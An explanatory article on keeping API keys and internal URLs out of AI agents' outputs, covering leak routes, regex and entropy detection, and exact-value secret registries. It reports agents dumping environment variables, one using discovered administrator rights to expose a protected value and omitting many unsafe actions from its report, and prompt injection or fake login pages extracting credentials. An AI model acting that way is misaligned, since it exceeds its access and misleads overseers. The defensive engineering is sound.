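# Redacting API keys, other secrets and internal URLs from the output of AI agents

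## How secrets enter an agent's context and where they can leave it

An AI agent is a large language model connected to tools that let it run commands, read files, query databases and send messages to finish a task for its user. Much of this work requires credentials, such as a payment service key to test a payment system or a database password to look up a customer. These credentials often end up in the text the model reads, and the model can repeat anything in that text. One defence is redaction, in which ordinary software searches a text before it goes any further and replaces each sensitive string with a harmless placeholder.

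A secret is a string that grants access to whoever holds it, such as a password, an access token, a private key or an API key (the string a program sends to an online service to show that it has permission to use the service). An internal address is a URL, host name or IP address meant for use only inside an organisation's network. It grants no access by itself, but an outsider can learn from it which systems exist and where a stolen key might work. Attackers can find and use leaked secrets quickly. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) describes a case that Microsoft disclosed in November 2026, in which an attacker's AI agent searched public code on GitHub and found an application's secret. Five minutes after the search began, the agent was pulling data from the cloud storage where the victim kept its keys.

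Redaction software usually looks for secrets with regular expressions. A regular expression describes a set of strings, such as "these four letters, then sixteen capitals or digits", and a program can search any text for matches. The search can produce false positives, which are harmless strings that the software redacts, and false negatives, which are secrets that it misses.

### The agent loop

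A language model only produces text, so another program, the executor, runs its tool calls and carries text to and from it. Developers also call this program a harness, scaffold or runtime. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The executor assembles instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends them to the model. If the model replies with a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this shell command", the executor runs the command, appends the output to the text it sent before, and sends the whole text again. This loop repeats until the model replies with a message for the user instead of a tool call.

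A model's context is all the text it receives at one step. In Codex, Bolin explains, each new context normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and Codex also includes the earlier exchanges when the user sends another message. The loop itself treats a password like any other text, so a password that enters the context normally stays there until the conversation gets too long and the executor replaces it with a summary, which may still contain the password.

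### From a file to the context

Suppose that a developer at an invented company, Northmill, keeps these two lines in a file called `.env`:

```
PAYMENTS_KEY=nm_live_9f3c71e0b8a24d65
PAYMENTS_URL=http://payments.int.northmill.example:8080
```

A `.env` file is a plain text file of settings that a program loads when it starts, which keeps the values out of the code. Secrets in this file can enter an agent's context without any attack. For example, a developer asks an agent why the payment test fails, and the model sensibly calls a shell command that prints the file. The executor runs the command and appends the two lines of output, which contain a key and an internal address, to the model's context.

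Command-line programs write their results to a channel called standard output. When a person runs a program, this text usually goes no further than the terminal window. An agent's model needs this text to learn whether a command worked, so the executor captures whatever the program prints, including any secrets, and copies it into the context. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, accordingly calls the `.env` file a convenience for developers and not a security boundary. A command can also read the file without naming it. For example, a search through every file in the project folder will print the Northmill key if the search term appears on the same line.

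Some secrets enter an agent's context without the agent running a command. Developers paste working keys into the instruction files that agents read at the start of a session. Radware's *The New .env* reports that in two-thirds of the repositories where the security company found a credential in such a file, the key appeared nowhere else in the project's documentation. Radware attributes this to the agent's need for a working key instead of a dummy value. Configuration files for MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools, also contain keys. GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting secrets, found 24,008 different secrets in these files, according to Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025*.

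Some programs also print keys that the agent didn't ask for. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied skills, packages of written instructions and scripts that a user installs to give an agent a new ability. They drew a random sample of 17,022 skills from a snapshot of 170,226 on the marketplace SkillsMP. Keyword searches and code analysis narrowed the sample to 3,156 candidates, mostly scripts in which a credential seemed to reach a print statement, a network request or a file. They ran every candidate in an isolated container stocked with mock keys, three times on an ordinary task and three times with hostile text planted in the material the skill had to read. Each mock key carried a marker so that they could trace a leak to the skill that caused it.

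Of these candidates, 1,427 did something suspicious. Three of the researchers reviewed them by hand and cleared 907, typically because the skill sent a credential only where its documentation said it would and its job required it. The remaining 520 skills, about 3% of the sample, leaked credentials and contained 1,708 separate issues. Chen and colleagues judged 83 malicious and attributed the leaks in the other 437 to careless developers.

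The careless skills accounted for 1,371 issues, and 1,007 of those (73.5%) fell into a category that consists largely of debug logging. That category makes up 59% of all 1,708 issues, including the malicious ones. A developer prints an access token to check that a login works, then forgets to delete the line before publishing. This does limited damage if the output stays on the developer's own screen, but an executor that captures standard output copies the token into the model's context for every user of the skill. One Google Workspace skill printed both of its login tokens in full, and asking a plain question about the output was then enough to retrieve them. The 3% prevalence figure comes from one marketplace and may well be too low, because the code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and did not follow a secret from one variable to another.

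### The exits

After that, a key rarely stays in one place. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) lists where copies accumulate: conversation history, execution logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages. The researchers work for Corvic, which sells a credential vault, but the list follows from how the agent loop works and does not depend on their product. The Northmill key can leave the agent's context by six routes.

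A secret can leave in the agent's reply, for example when the agent explains that a test failed because an API key has expired and quotes the key. This does little harm if the only reader is the developer who owns the key, but agents also write to customers, in tickets and on public sites. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) scanned posts and comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found 572 strings from 101 agents that matched the pattern of an API key, along with internal URLs and IP addresses. Some of the strings may be dummy keys, since a match shows only that a string has the right format.

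The arguments of later tool calls are less visible, because the user may see only that the agent called a tool. The model may write the key into its next command to test the payment service directly. If the tool makes a web request or runs on another company's server, the key goes to whichever server receives the call.

Secrets last longer in files and commits. For many coding agents the main product is the code they write, as Bolin points out, and a model that has read a working key can write it into a test script. Once the agent commits the script (saves it as a version in the Git history), deleting the line later does not remove the key from that history. Help Net Security reports that GitGuardian's researchers planted nine credentials in a simulated repository and set an agent to examine it. The agent found eight, including a key that the next commit had deleted. GitGuardian also counted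 28.6 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, and commits co-written by Claude Code leaked secrets at roughly double the usual rate. Help Net Security attributes the difference more to the pace of AI-assisted work than to a fault in one assistant. Executors also write their own files. Claude Code saves in a settings file the commands that a developer has permanently approved, including any keys in them, and the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of that file, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*.

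Logs and traces record the session. Claude Code stores its transcripts unencrypted on the user's machine, by default for 30 days, and Anthropic's *claude directory* warns that if a command prints a credential, the credential is saved in the transcript. A trace is a structured record of each step, which developers often send to a monitoring service. What it contains depends largely on default settings. AI SDK, a toolkit for building agents, records the model's inputs and outputs unless the developer turns this off. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of a widely used tracing standard, includes a field for the full chat history, including tool results, but the field is off unless the developer turns it on.

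Saved memory carries text from one session to the next. The best measurements cover confidential facts about users, such as their occupation, rather than keys. In *AgentTell* (2026), agents wrote the fact into memory in 93.3% of sessions when the task required it and in 25.5% when it did not. Once in memory, the fact leaked at similar rates in both cases (81.3% and 84.8%). If keys behave similarly, an agent that notes down the Northmill key "for next time" could leak it in a later session that doesn't need it.

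In sessions that use a hosted model, the last exit is the model provider. The executor sends the context to the provider's servers at each step, so the Northmill key leaves the company with the first model call after the file was read. Redacting the agent's final reply can't prevent this, because the key has already been sent. This exposes the key far less than a public commit would, and the contract with the provider determines what happens to it. Anthropic deletes its API customers' inputs and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties and for enforcing its usage policy, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. Business customers can arrange for no retention, while Anthropic's *Data usage* gives a period of five years for consumers who let the company train on their data.

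### Three causes of a leak

A secret leaves an agent's context because the agent repeats it while doing its task, because a user asks for it, or because text from an outsider steers the agent into revealing it.

An agent can leak secrets during ordinary work without anyone intending harm. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* reports a case described by the security vendor NordLayer, in which a quality engineer had an AI coding assistant review software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to one access token in a configuration file that also held production passwords, a token for the internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time its contents went to an external AI service. When a fresh copy of the project lacked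 the file, the assistant printed all the computer's environment variables (named values that the operating system passes to programs, often including keys) and exposed more credentials. It then acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the credentials. NordLayer observed the sessions with its own monitoring product and benefits from alarm about such leaks, and the report does not name the affected firm, so the case illustrates how these leaks can happen but is not evidence of how often they do.

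*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the pattern by giving agents simple tasks and simulating harmless faults, such as a missing file or a refused permission. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs, the agent did something unsafe of at least medium severity, and it left about half of these actions out of its report to the user. The count includes every kind of overreach, from web scraping to unsolicited email, so it does not measure how often keys leak. But in one run, an agent that could not open a protected file discovered that it had administrator rights and dumped the entire environment, including the protected value and the researchers' OpenAI key.

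An agent can also publish material because the task seems to call for it. TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* reports that the security firm Glow Security found more than 13,000 screenshots that agents had placed in public repositories. Developers had asked for proof that a visual fix worked, and the agents could not attach images to a private code review from the command line. Searching text for secrets would not find a key that appears in a screenshot.

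Whether an agent should give a user a secret depends on who the user is. NordLayer's Vakaris Noreika says that engineers often tell assistants to fetch credentials, and those engineers may be entitled to them. A customer talking to a company's support agent is not entitled to the company's database password. Yet both requests reach the model as a user's message. A customer can also trigger a leak without knowing what the agent holds. Kenney and colleagues include requests for the agent's hidden instructions among the triggers, since developers sometimes put keys there.

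An outsider can extract secrets through prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions the outsider has placed in a web page, email or document. The user has asked for something harmless, and the hostile text arrives as a tool result. In the skills study, 237 of the 437 careless skills leaked when they processed such text but leaked in at most one of three ordinary runs. This is hard to reconcile with the study's headline claim that 466 of the 520 affected skills leak "during normal execution". The safer interpretation is that careless handling makes a leak possible, but many skills leak reliably only when they process hostile text.

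Hostile text can make an agent leak secrets without giving it an instruction. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi et al., 2026) gave seven models invented account details and showed them fake login pages that looked like the next step of the task. When the user supplied the link and asked the agent to log in, every model submitted account details to a fake page in at least some of the runs. When the agent was only sorting an inbox and nobody had mentioned logging in, all seven still leaked details, though less often, and all seven left more of the genuine requests undone. In this test the agent is supposed to send the password to the real page, so a filter that searches outgoing text for the password would also have to check the destination to tell a genuine login from a fake one.

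## Finding credentials by their format

An executor can find many secrets without a list of them, because services often issue keys in a recognisable format. In format matching, the executor compares each text with a set of regular expressions, usually one for each kind of key, and replaces whatever matches.

### Reading one pattern

AWS, Amazon's cloud service, issues its long-term access keys in pairs. The access key ID works like a user name and the secret access key like a password, and a program needs both to log in. AWS gives `AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE` as an example of an ID and `wJalrXUtnFEMI/K7MDENG/bPxRfiCYEXAMPLEKEY` as an example of a secret key. Long-term key IDs begin with AKIA, so a short regular expression can find them. Jackson, in *Secrets Detection… What to look for when choosing a tool*, gives the usual one:

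```
AKIA[0-9A-Z]{16}
```

The first four letters, AKIA, match only themselves. The square brackets match any one digit or capital letter, and `{16}` means sixteen of these in a row. The software looks for AKIA in the text and, if the next sixteen characters are all digits or capital letters, replaces the whole twenty-character string.

This pattern is slightly too broad. Jackson points out that it also matches `AKIA1234567890123456`, an obvious dummy. Adobe's *Uncovering the hidden identities within AWS access keys* describes decoding the part after the prefix as Base32, an encoding that normally uses only capitals and the digits 2 to 7. A pattern limited to those characters would not match the dummy, which contains 0, 1, 8 and 9. The narrower pattern would improve redaction only a little, since replacing a dummy key rarely does harm.

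A pattern also needs to specify where a match can start and end. Trellix's *Amazon Web Services Keys* puts `\b` at both ends of its pattern to require a word boundary, where a letter, digit or underscore meets any other kind of character or the start or end of the text. Boundaries matter most for short prefixes. OpenAI's keys begin with `sk-`, which also appears at the end of "disk-". Without a boundary, a rule for `sk-` and at least sixteen more characters would redact everything after `di` in a harmless machine name such as `disk-cleanup-worker-7f9c`.

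A more serious problem is that AKIA marks the less sensitive half of the pair. The secret access key has no prefix, and Trellix's pattern for it matches any 40 characters drawn from letters, digits and three symbols. The pattern therefore also matches the hash that identifies each Git commit, which has 40 hexadecimal characters (0 to 9 and a to f).

### The main families of patterns

Credentials with a vendor's prefix are the easiest to match. GitHub's personal tokens begin with `ghp_`, Slack's bot tokens with `xoxb-` and Google's API keys with `AIza`. Each matching rule covers one vendor, so scanners need many rules. *SecretSifter* (2026), a scanner for web traffic, has 134 rules for vendor-specific formats. Another 52 cover keys with less distinctive formats, such as Twilio's, and apply only if a keyword for the vendor appears nearby.

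Private keys usually come in PEM blocks, a text format that puts a line containing BEGIN and PRIVATE KEY before the key and a matching END line after it. A redaction rule has to match across line breaks and remove everything between those two lines. If a command prints only the first lines of the file, a rule that requires both the BEGIN and END lines misses the part of the key that was printed.

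A JSON Web Token (JWT) is a signed token with three parts separated by dots. The first part is a small piece of JSON encoded in Base64. This JSON starts with a brace, a quotation mark and a letter, which Base64 turns into `eyJ`. Other encoded JSON also starts that way, so a rule that also requires the two dots will produce fewer false positives.

A bearer header is a line that a program sends with a web request to show its token. It consists of `Authorization: Bearer` followed by the token. The token can have any format, so a redaction rule finds it by the words in front of it. The rule in *caretta 0.14.4*, a software package with a redaction module, captures those words and the token separately so that the software can replace only the token.

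Detecting secrets in assignments such as `PASSWORD=value` also depends on the words before the value. Caretta's general rule looks for names such as "api_key", "token", "secret" or "password", followed by an equals sign or colon, and matches everything up to the next space, comma or semicolon. It would miss the Northmill key, since `PAYMENTS_KEY` contains none of the listed names. It would also match the line of code `token = get_token()` and remove the function call, which an agent working on that code needs to see.

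Small differences in such a rule change what it finds. *agent-shield 0.8.7* has a longer list, but its rule requires a word boundary before the name. Regular expressions count an underscore as part of a word, so the rule matches `PASSWORD=` but misses `DB_PASSWORD=`. In *aicx 0.6.6*, an expression matches any assignment to a name in capitals, and ordinary code then checks whether the start or end of the name marks it as sensitive. That could cover `PAYMENTS_KEY` if the endings include `_KEY`.

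### Why issuers add prefixes and checksums

GitHub changed its tokens in 2021 to make them easier to find. Many of the old ones were 40 hexadecimal characters, which GitHub said could not be distinguished from other data such as SHA hashes, which Git uses to identify commits. The new tokens begin with `gh`, a letter for the type of token and an underscore. Base64 text does not normally contain underscores, so a random encoded string is unlikely to look like a token. GitHub expected the prefix alone to bring false positives in its own scanning down to 0.5%.

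The last six characters are a checksum, a short value that anyone can calculate from the rest of the token. *keyhog-scanner 0.5.39* shows how a scanner tests it:

1. Remove `ghp_` and confirm that 36 letters and digits remain.
2. Apply CRC32, a standard checksum formula, to the first 30.
3. Write the result as six characters using digits, capitals and lower-case letters.
4. Compare them with the last six characters of the token.

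A random ending would pass this test about once in 57 billion tries. The test needs no network connection, so a redactor can run it locally. A regular expression cannot do the arithmetic, so the test must run separately after the match. Commercial scanners now use such format checks to discard candidates. In August 2026, GitGuardian's general-purpose rules stopped reporting GitHub and npm tokens that fail validation (*Detection Engine Updates Version 2.169.1*, 2026).

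Strict checks stop working when an issuer changes its format. GitHub (2026) announced in April that tokens beginning with `ghs_`, which it issues to apps, would grow from 40 characters to about 520. The new tokens consist of the prefix, the app's ID, an underscore and a JWT. An older rule in Debian's *github.go*, a file from the secret scanner Gitleaks, requires exactly 36 letters and digits after the prefix. The rule doesn't match the new tokens because the underscore after the app's ID comes before the 36th character.

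Caretta's rule for GitHub tokens matches underscores but not dots, so on a new token it would stop at the first dot and leave most of the JWT, including the signature, unredacted. The pattern that GitHub (2026) recommends, `ghs_[A-Za-z0-9\.\-_]{36,}`, also matches dots and hyphens and sets no maximum length. GitHub also advises developers to treat tokens as opaque strings and avoid fixed patterns. A redactor that finds tokens by their format can't follow that advice, so somebody has to keep its rules up to date.

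### Measuring randomness

Some keys have no prefix and appear under no telling name. Scanners look for these by measuring how random a string appears, using Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the string that each distinct character makes up, and the sum runs over the distinct characters. The result is in bits per character. In the eight-letter string "password", six letters appear once, so each has p = 1/8 and contributes 1/8 × 3 = 0.375 bits. The letter s appears twice, so it has p = 1/4 and contributes 1/4 × 2 = 0.5 bits. The total is 6 × 0.375 + 0.5 = 2.75 bits per character.

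The software flags a string whose entropy exceeds a threshold. SecretSifter's default is 3.5, while *redact* (2026), a package that removes secrets from agent transcripts, uses 4.5. A string of n characters has an entropy of at most log₂ n, which it reaches when all the characters are different. An AWS key ID has 20 characters, so its entropy is at most 4.32 and can never exceed a threshold of 4.5. A string needs at least 23 characters to exceed that threshold.

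A string's alphabet also limits its entropy. Hexadecimal text uses only 16 characters, so its entropy can't exceed log₂ 16 = 4 bits per character at any length. A threshold of 4.5 therefore misses every hexadecimal key, including GitHub's old tokens. A threshold of 3.5 flags most long hexadecimal keys, but also most commit hashes, which look the same. GitGuardian's *Building reliable secrets detection* lists file paths, URLs and database IDs as other frequent false alarms and concludes that entropy can't be used alone in an automated process.

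Developers therefore combine entropy with other evidence. SecretSifter ignores hexadecimal strings unless the surrounding text concerns cryptography. The redact package adds more than 260 format rules, which can find the shorter keys that its entropy test misses. It also parses JSON so that it can skip ID fields, where the entropy test would otherwise corrupt harmless identifiers. GitGuardian recommends testing a candidate secret against the service that issued it. This suits a scanner that searches code for leaks, but in a redactor it would delay every tool call and send a possible secret over the network.

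*Rare Not Random*, by the maintainer of the scanner Betterleaks (writing as lookingatcomputer), proposes a replacement for entropy for detecting secrets. Language models read text in chunks called tokens. Common words are single tokens, while unfamiliar strings break into many, so dividing a string's length by its number of tokens gives random keys a low score. One 24-character example in GitHub's format breaks into 22 tokens and scores 1.1, far below the proposed cutoff of 2.5. On a labelled collection, the measure missed far fewer secrets than entropy did, but it does poorly on passwords made of ordinary words, such as "password123".

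### Poolside's rules on a sample output

Poolside's coding agent has a well-documented redactor of this kind, which searches users' messages and tool output before the model receives them. According to Poolside, it has 28 built-in patterns, mostly vendor prefixes, with further rules for JWTs, bearer headers and private-key blocks. Administrators and users can add patterns, which the software merges with the built-in ones, but nobody can remove a built-in rule. The built-in rules therefore still apply if an agent or a careless colleague edits the project's settings file, which supplies some of the added patterns.

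Poolside also rejects any custom pattern that matches ordinary code such as `function`, `true` or an empty string, since a pattern like `.*` would erase the whole output. It reports an invalid pattern as an error instead of skipping it, so the user doesn't rely on a rule that isn't running.

Suppose that an agent at Northmill runs a debugging script, which prints these lines:

```
AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID=AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE
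AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY=wJalrXUtnFEMI/K7MDENG/bPxRfiCYEXAMPLEKEY
DB_PASSWORD=harbour42
PAYMENTS_KEY=nm_live_9f3c71e0b8a24d65
Authorization: Bearer q7Zt2mXw9LbV4kRs8NcD1hYf
last commit: 8c1f04e7a92b5d3360fe1b7ac4d8925e70b3f6a1
<div class="sk-loading-spinner-large">
```

Poolside lists its prefixes but not its full regular expressions, so the table relies on the assumption that its `sk-` rule resembles caretta's, which matches `sk-` followed by at least sixteen letters, digits, hyphens or underscores. The third column adds caretta's assignment rule, and the last column gives the entropy of the sensitive or suspicious string in each line.

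| Line | Poolside's built-in formats | With an assignment rule added | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS key ID | Replaced | Replaced | 3.68 |
| AWS secret key | Missed | Missed | 4.66 |
| Database password | Missed | Replaced | 2.95 |
| Northmill key | Missed | Missed | 4.42 |
| Bearer token | Replaced | Replaced, if the bearer rule runs first | 4.58 |
| Commit hash | Kept | Kept | 3.97 |
| Web page style name | Wrongly replaced | Wrongly replaced | 3.61 |

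The built-in rules remove the AWS key ID but leave the AWS secret key in the text. The assignment rule doesn't catch the secret key either, because in `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY` the word "secret" is not next to the equals sign and "access_key" is not on caretta's list. An entropy threshold of 3.5 would flag every line except the password, including the two harmless ones. A threshold of 4.5 would flag only the AWS secret key and the bearer token.

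Northmill can easily fix one of these gaps by adding the pattern `nm_live_[0-9a-f]{16}` for its own keys. It could add Trellix's 40-character pattern for AWS secret keys, but this would remove every commit hash from the agent's view. Poolside's test for over-broad patterns probably wouldn't reject the AWS pattern, since none of the strings Poolside lists is 40 characters long. Amp, another coding agent, has a redactor that does cover password fields, according to its *Security Reference*. Amp calls the redactor best-effort and warns that it may miss secrets in non-standard or encoded forms.

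When a pattern matches in tool output, Poolside warns the user but not the agent. The company reasons that strings in a secret's format shouldn't normally appear there, so a match may mean a credential is exposed. Each warning appears only once per session. In this example the AWS key ID would trigger it, but in another session a harmless style name might trigger it first, and a real key that appeared later might then produce no new warning.

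### Overlapping matches and rule order

Two rules often match the same text. For example, GitHub's new app tokens contain a JWT, so both the `ghs_` rule and the JWT rule can match. This does no harm if either rule removes the part that grants access. But some redactors apply each rule to the output of the previous one, so an early rule can remove text that a later rule needs in order to match.

This could happen with Caretta's expressions on the bearer line in the sample. "Authorization" is on the assignment rule's list, and the rule takes everything up to the next space. If the assignment rule ran first, it would replace the word "Bearer" and leave the token in place. The bearer rule would then find no "Bearer" to match, and the token would reach the model. If the bearer rule runs first, it removes the token, and the assignment rule replaces only the harmless word that remains.

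The usual remedy is to run the most specific rules first. Aicx redacts private-key blocks and then bearer headers. The blocks come first because a rule that changed part of a block's first line would prevent the block rule from recognising the rest. *codex-recall 0.1.3* starts with environment-variable assignments, but it also redacts bearer headers before applying its general rule for names and values. Alternatively, the software can run every rule on the original text, record where each match starts and ends, and merge overlapping matches before replacing them. One rule's replacement then can't stop another rule from matching a secret, although a broad rule will still remove harmless text.

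The order of the rules also affects labels. Amp's placeholder names the type of secret it replaced. Anthropic's keys begin with `sk-ant-`, so they also match the general `sk-` rule for OpenAI keys, and a redactor that tried the general rule first would mislabel them.

### Patterns that run too slowly

Some regular expressions take an enormous amount of time on certain inputs, so an outsider can stall the agent by putting such an input in a web page or email that the agent reads.

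Some patterns can be slow to match because many regular expression engines use backtracking: they try one way of matching the text and, if that fails, go back and try another. The pattern `(a+)+$` matches one or more groups of the letter a at the end of a text. If a different character follows the last a, the match must fail, but a backtracking engine first tries every way of dividing the letters into groups. Three letters can be grouped in four ways, and each further letter doubles the number. *re2 1.0.1*, a package for the programming language Dart, reports that Dart's standard engine took about 3 seconds on a 28-character string, while an engine without backtracking took a few hundred microseconds.

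This weakness is common in software. GCVE's *Inefficient Regular Expression Complexity* lists 904 vulnerabilities of this type. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-26006* (2026) describes one in AutoGPT, a platform for building agents, whose versions before 0.6.32 used unsafe patterns to extract code from text. In a redactor, a stalled match would delay the agent's next step. A time limit would end the wait, but the executor would then have to discard the tool result or pass it on without fully searching it.

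Poolside requires custom patterns to use the syntax of RE2, a regular expression engine that Google built to avoid exponential running times. Google's *RE2* (2010) explains that such times would have been a serious problem because the company ran regular expressions on large amounts of data. RE2 follows all the alternatives at once as it reads the text. Google's *RE2, a regular expression library* states that the engine guarantees a matching time that grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The standard regular expression engines of Go and Rust offer the same guarantee.

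RE2 leaves out features that need backtracking, such as look-around, which tests the characters beside a match without including them in it. A rule for AWS secret keys could use look-around to require exactly 40 characters with no further letter, digit or symbol on either side. With RE2, the developer has to use word boundaries, which are less exact, or check the neighbouring characters in ordinary code.

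The guarantee also covers only one match at a time, while a redactor has to find all of them. iev.ee's *finding all regex matches has always been O(n²)* shows that certain patterns make an engine scan the rest of the text again after each match, so the time grows with the square of the length. With such a pattern, the author's own engine in its normal mode took 73 milliseconds on 10,000 characters and 1.8 seconds on 50,000. The slowdown happens only when an unusual pattern is run on a long text that suits it. `AKIA[0-9A-Z]{16}` is safe because each attempt to match it reads at most twenty characters. The risk comes from custom rules that begin with an open-ended piece such as `.*`, so an executor that accepts these should also limit how much text it searches at once.

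## Finding secret values the executor already knows

In exact-value matching, the executor compares text with a list of secret values that it already holds. Suppose the script at Northmill had printed "login as app with harbour42 refused" instead of `DB_PASSWORD=harbour42`. None of the format rules described so far would find the password, because it has low entropy, no prefix and no name like `DB_PASSWORD` next to it. But if the executor supplied the password to the script, it can search the output for `harbour42`.

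The executor adds each secret to a registry when it hands the secret to a tool. It then searches the tool's output for every value in the registry and replaces any match with a placeholder. This works for secrets in any format, including passwords made of ordinary words. It also works for AWS secret keys, which a format rule can't distinguish from commit hashes. The executor replaces only the 40-character string it handed to the tool, so the hashes stay in the output.

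Exact-value matching can't find a secret that the executor never issued. If a user pastes a key into the conversation, or the agent prints a `.env` file that the executor didn't load, the registry contains nothing to match. A registered secret can also lead to an unregistered one. GitLab, whose software includes a build server (a system that compiles and tests code automatically), describes jobs that send credentials to another service and get back a temporary token. Nobody has registered the new token, so it can appear in the log in plain text. GitHub warns of a similar gap when developers keep a large secret in an encrypted file and register only the passphrase. Anything a job prints from the decrypted file stays visible.

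### Searching for many values at once

A simple redactor searches the text once for each registered value, which takes longer as the registry grows. The Aho-Corasick algorithm, which Alfred Aho and Margaret Corasick invented in 1975, finds all the values in one pass. It first arranges the values in a tree, where those with the same beginning share a branch, then follows the tree as it reads the text one character at a time.

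Suppose the registry contains `harbour42` and `bourbon9`, and the text contains `harbourbon9`. After reading "harbour", the algorithm needs a 4 to match `harbour42` but finds a b. The last four letters it read, "bour", are also the start of `bourbon9`, so it follows a stored link to that branch and continues from there without going back in the text. The search time grows only with the length of the text and the number of matches, so no input can stall it the way some inputs stall a backtracking regular expression.

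The algorithm also reports overlapping matches, and the redactor should replace longer values first. For example, Northmill might register both the password `harbour42` and the complete database address `postgres://app:harbour42@db.int.northmill.example`. If the redactor replaced the password first, the address would no longer match, and the user name and internal host name would stay in the text.

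### Masking in build logs

Build servers used exact-value matching before AI agents did. Like an agent's executor, a build server runs commands that need credentials and records what they print, often in a log that many people can read. In GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, a developer stores each secret under a name and refers to that name in a workflow, the file that lists the commands to run. GitHub's *Secrets* explains that the service then redacts the stored values from the workflow's log. The program that runs each job does the redacting and can redact only the secrets used in that job, so if a job prints a key that only another job uses, the key may stay in the log.

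GitHub combines this with format matching for 14 kinds of credentials, including JWTs, bearer headers, database connection strings and several types of Azure key, according to its *Secrets reference*. A job can also use the `add-mask` command to register more values while it runs. This covers temporary tokens if the developer registers each one before anything prints it.

GitHub doesn't guarantee that masking will work, because a program can change a secret in many ways before printing it. An older GitHub guide, for a version of its server software discontinued in January 2023, calls masking "not a true security boundary" because anyone who can run commands in a job can deliberately print a secret in altered form.

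### Registries for agents

GitHub now applies the same method to its Agentic Workflows, which run coding agents inside GitHub Actions. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes agent execution as an extension of the build-server model. Before a workflow uploads its logs and other output files, a redaction step collects the names of the secrets the workflow refers to and searches the files for their exact values. GitHub's *Security Architecture* specifies that this step runs even if the workflow has failed, which is useful because error messages often contain credentials. The step compares plain strings and doesn't build a regular expression from each secret. Characters such as `.` or `*` in a password have a special meaning in a regular expression and could make it match the wrong text.

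OpenHands, an open-source platform for software agents, uses its registry to supply secrets as well as to remove them. At Northmill, it would work like this:

1. A developer registers `harbour42` under the name `DB_PASSWORD`.
2. The agent writes a shell command that contains `$DB_PASSWORD`.
3. The executor finds the name in the command and sets an environment variable of that name to the password. The shell inserts the value when it runs the command.
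4. The executor searches the output for `harbour42` and replaces it with `<secret-hidden>`.

If this works, the model's context contains the name of the secret but never its value. The command still receives the value, unlike in designs where the agent's process never holds it. OpenHands' *Secret Registry* includes a short test of the masking, in which a developer asks the agent to print a secret with `echo`.

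Each OpenHands conversation has its own registry, according to *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025). A registered secret can be a fixed string or a function that fetches the current value, and a developer can replace a secret mid-conversation. A registry should keep the replaced value, because earlier files and logs may still contain it and the service may still accept it for a while.

Letta Code, a coding agent, follows almost the same procedure. It tells the agent which secret names are available and replaces a value in the output with `NAME=<REDACTED>`, which shows the agent that the secret reached the command. Letta's *Secrets* says that the executor looks for names in the command but not inside a script that the command runs, so if a script needs `GITHUB_TOKEN`, the agent has to mention that name in the command that starts the script. Letta's documentation describes scrubbing only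 for the output of shell commands. If a command saved the token to a file and the agent then opened the file with a tool other than the shell, the executor would have to search that tool's result too in order to redact the token.

Sim, an open-source platform for agent workflows, tries to follow secrets from one run to the next. It activates a secret in a run's registry only when the run uses it, and replaces the value with the variable's name before text goes to the model, a trace or a file. Sim also stores an encrypted record of the data's origin with each file, table or memory that a run saves, so that a later run doesn't treat data containing a secret as clean. If a run's own record is incomplete, Sim withholds the text. If stored data has an unknown origin, Sim allows the read and records it in an audit log, because blocking it could lock teams out of their own tables. An old secret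 could therefore still get through.

### Values too short to replace safely

Some secrets are so short that replacing them would damage the text. If Northmill registered the PIN `2026`, the redactor would remove the year from every 2026 date. Sim therefore replaces only values of at least eight characters. The company argues that anyone who can see the surrounding text can usually guess a very short value, and that length predicts accidental matches better than entropy does.

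GitLab's build server has the same minimum. The rules in Debian's *maskable.rb*, a file from GitLab's source code, also exclude any value with a space or line break. These limits leave some real secrets unprotected. GitLab's *Prevent credential leakage by reducing masked variables restrictions* proposes relaxing them, provided that wider masking doesn't use too much time or memory or make the log unreadable.

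In February 2026, GitHub lowered the minimum secret length for redaction in Agentic Workflows from eight characters to six. *Reduce custom secret minimum length threshold from 8 to 6 characters* (2026) explains that the old limit missed API keys of six or seven characters. However, the redaction step leaves the first three characters of each secret visible to help with debugging, which exposes half of a six-character secret.

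A lower minimum length also causes more ordinary words to be redacted. In *Why is "fortran" censored in the log display?*, GitHub user mathomp4 found that GitHub Actions was masking the name of the programming language Fortran throughout a log. The user had recently stored the Docker Hub user name "fortran" as a secret. A six-character minimum would still mask this seven-letter word, but an eight-character minimum would not. The masking also revealed the secret, since a reader could easily guess the missing word from context.

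Even eight characters can be too few if the secret is a common word. Some developers leave a test database with the password `postgres`, which is also the name of the database software. Registering it would remove every mention of the software from the agent's view. It is better to change the password to a random one.

### Values that change form

An exact match fails if a single character differs, and programs often change a secret for ordinary reasons before printing it. The table shows how this could happen to secrets from the earlier examples.

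| Change | Registered value | Text in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Reading one field from JSON | `{"user":"app","password":"harbour42"}` | `harbour42` |
| URL encoding | `wJalrXUtnFEMI/K7MDENG/bPxRfiCYEXAMPLEKEY` | `wJalrXUtnFEMI%2FK7MDENG%2FbPxRfiCYEXAMPLEKEY` |
| Truncation | `nm_live_9f3c71e0b8a24d65` | `nm_live_9f3c71e0b8` |
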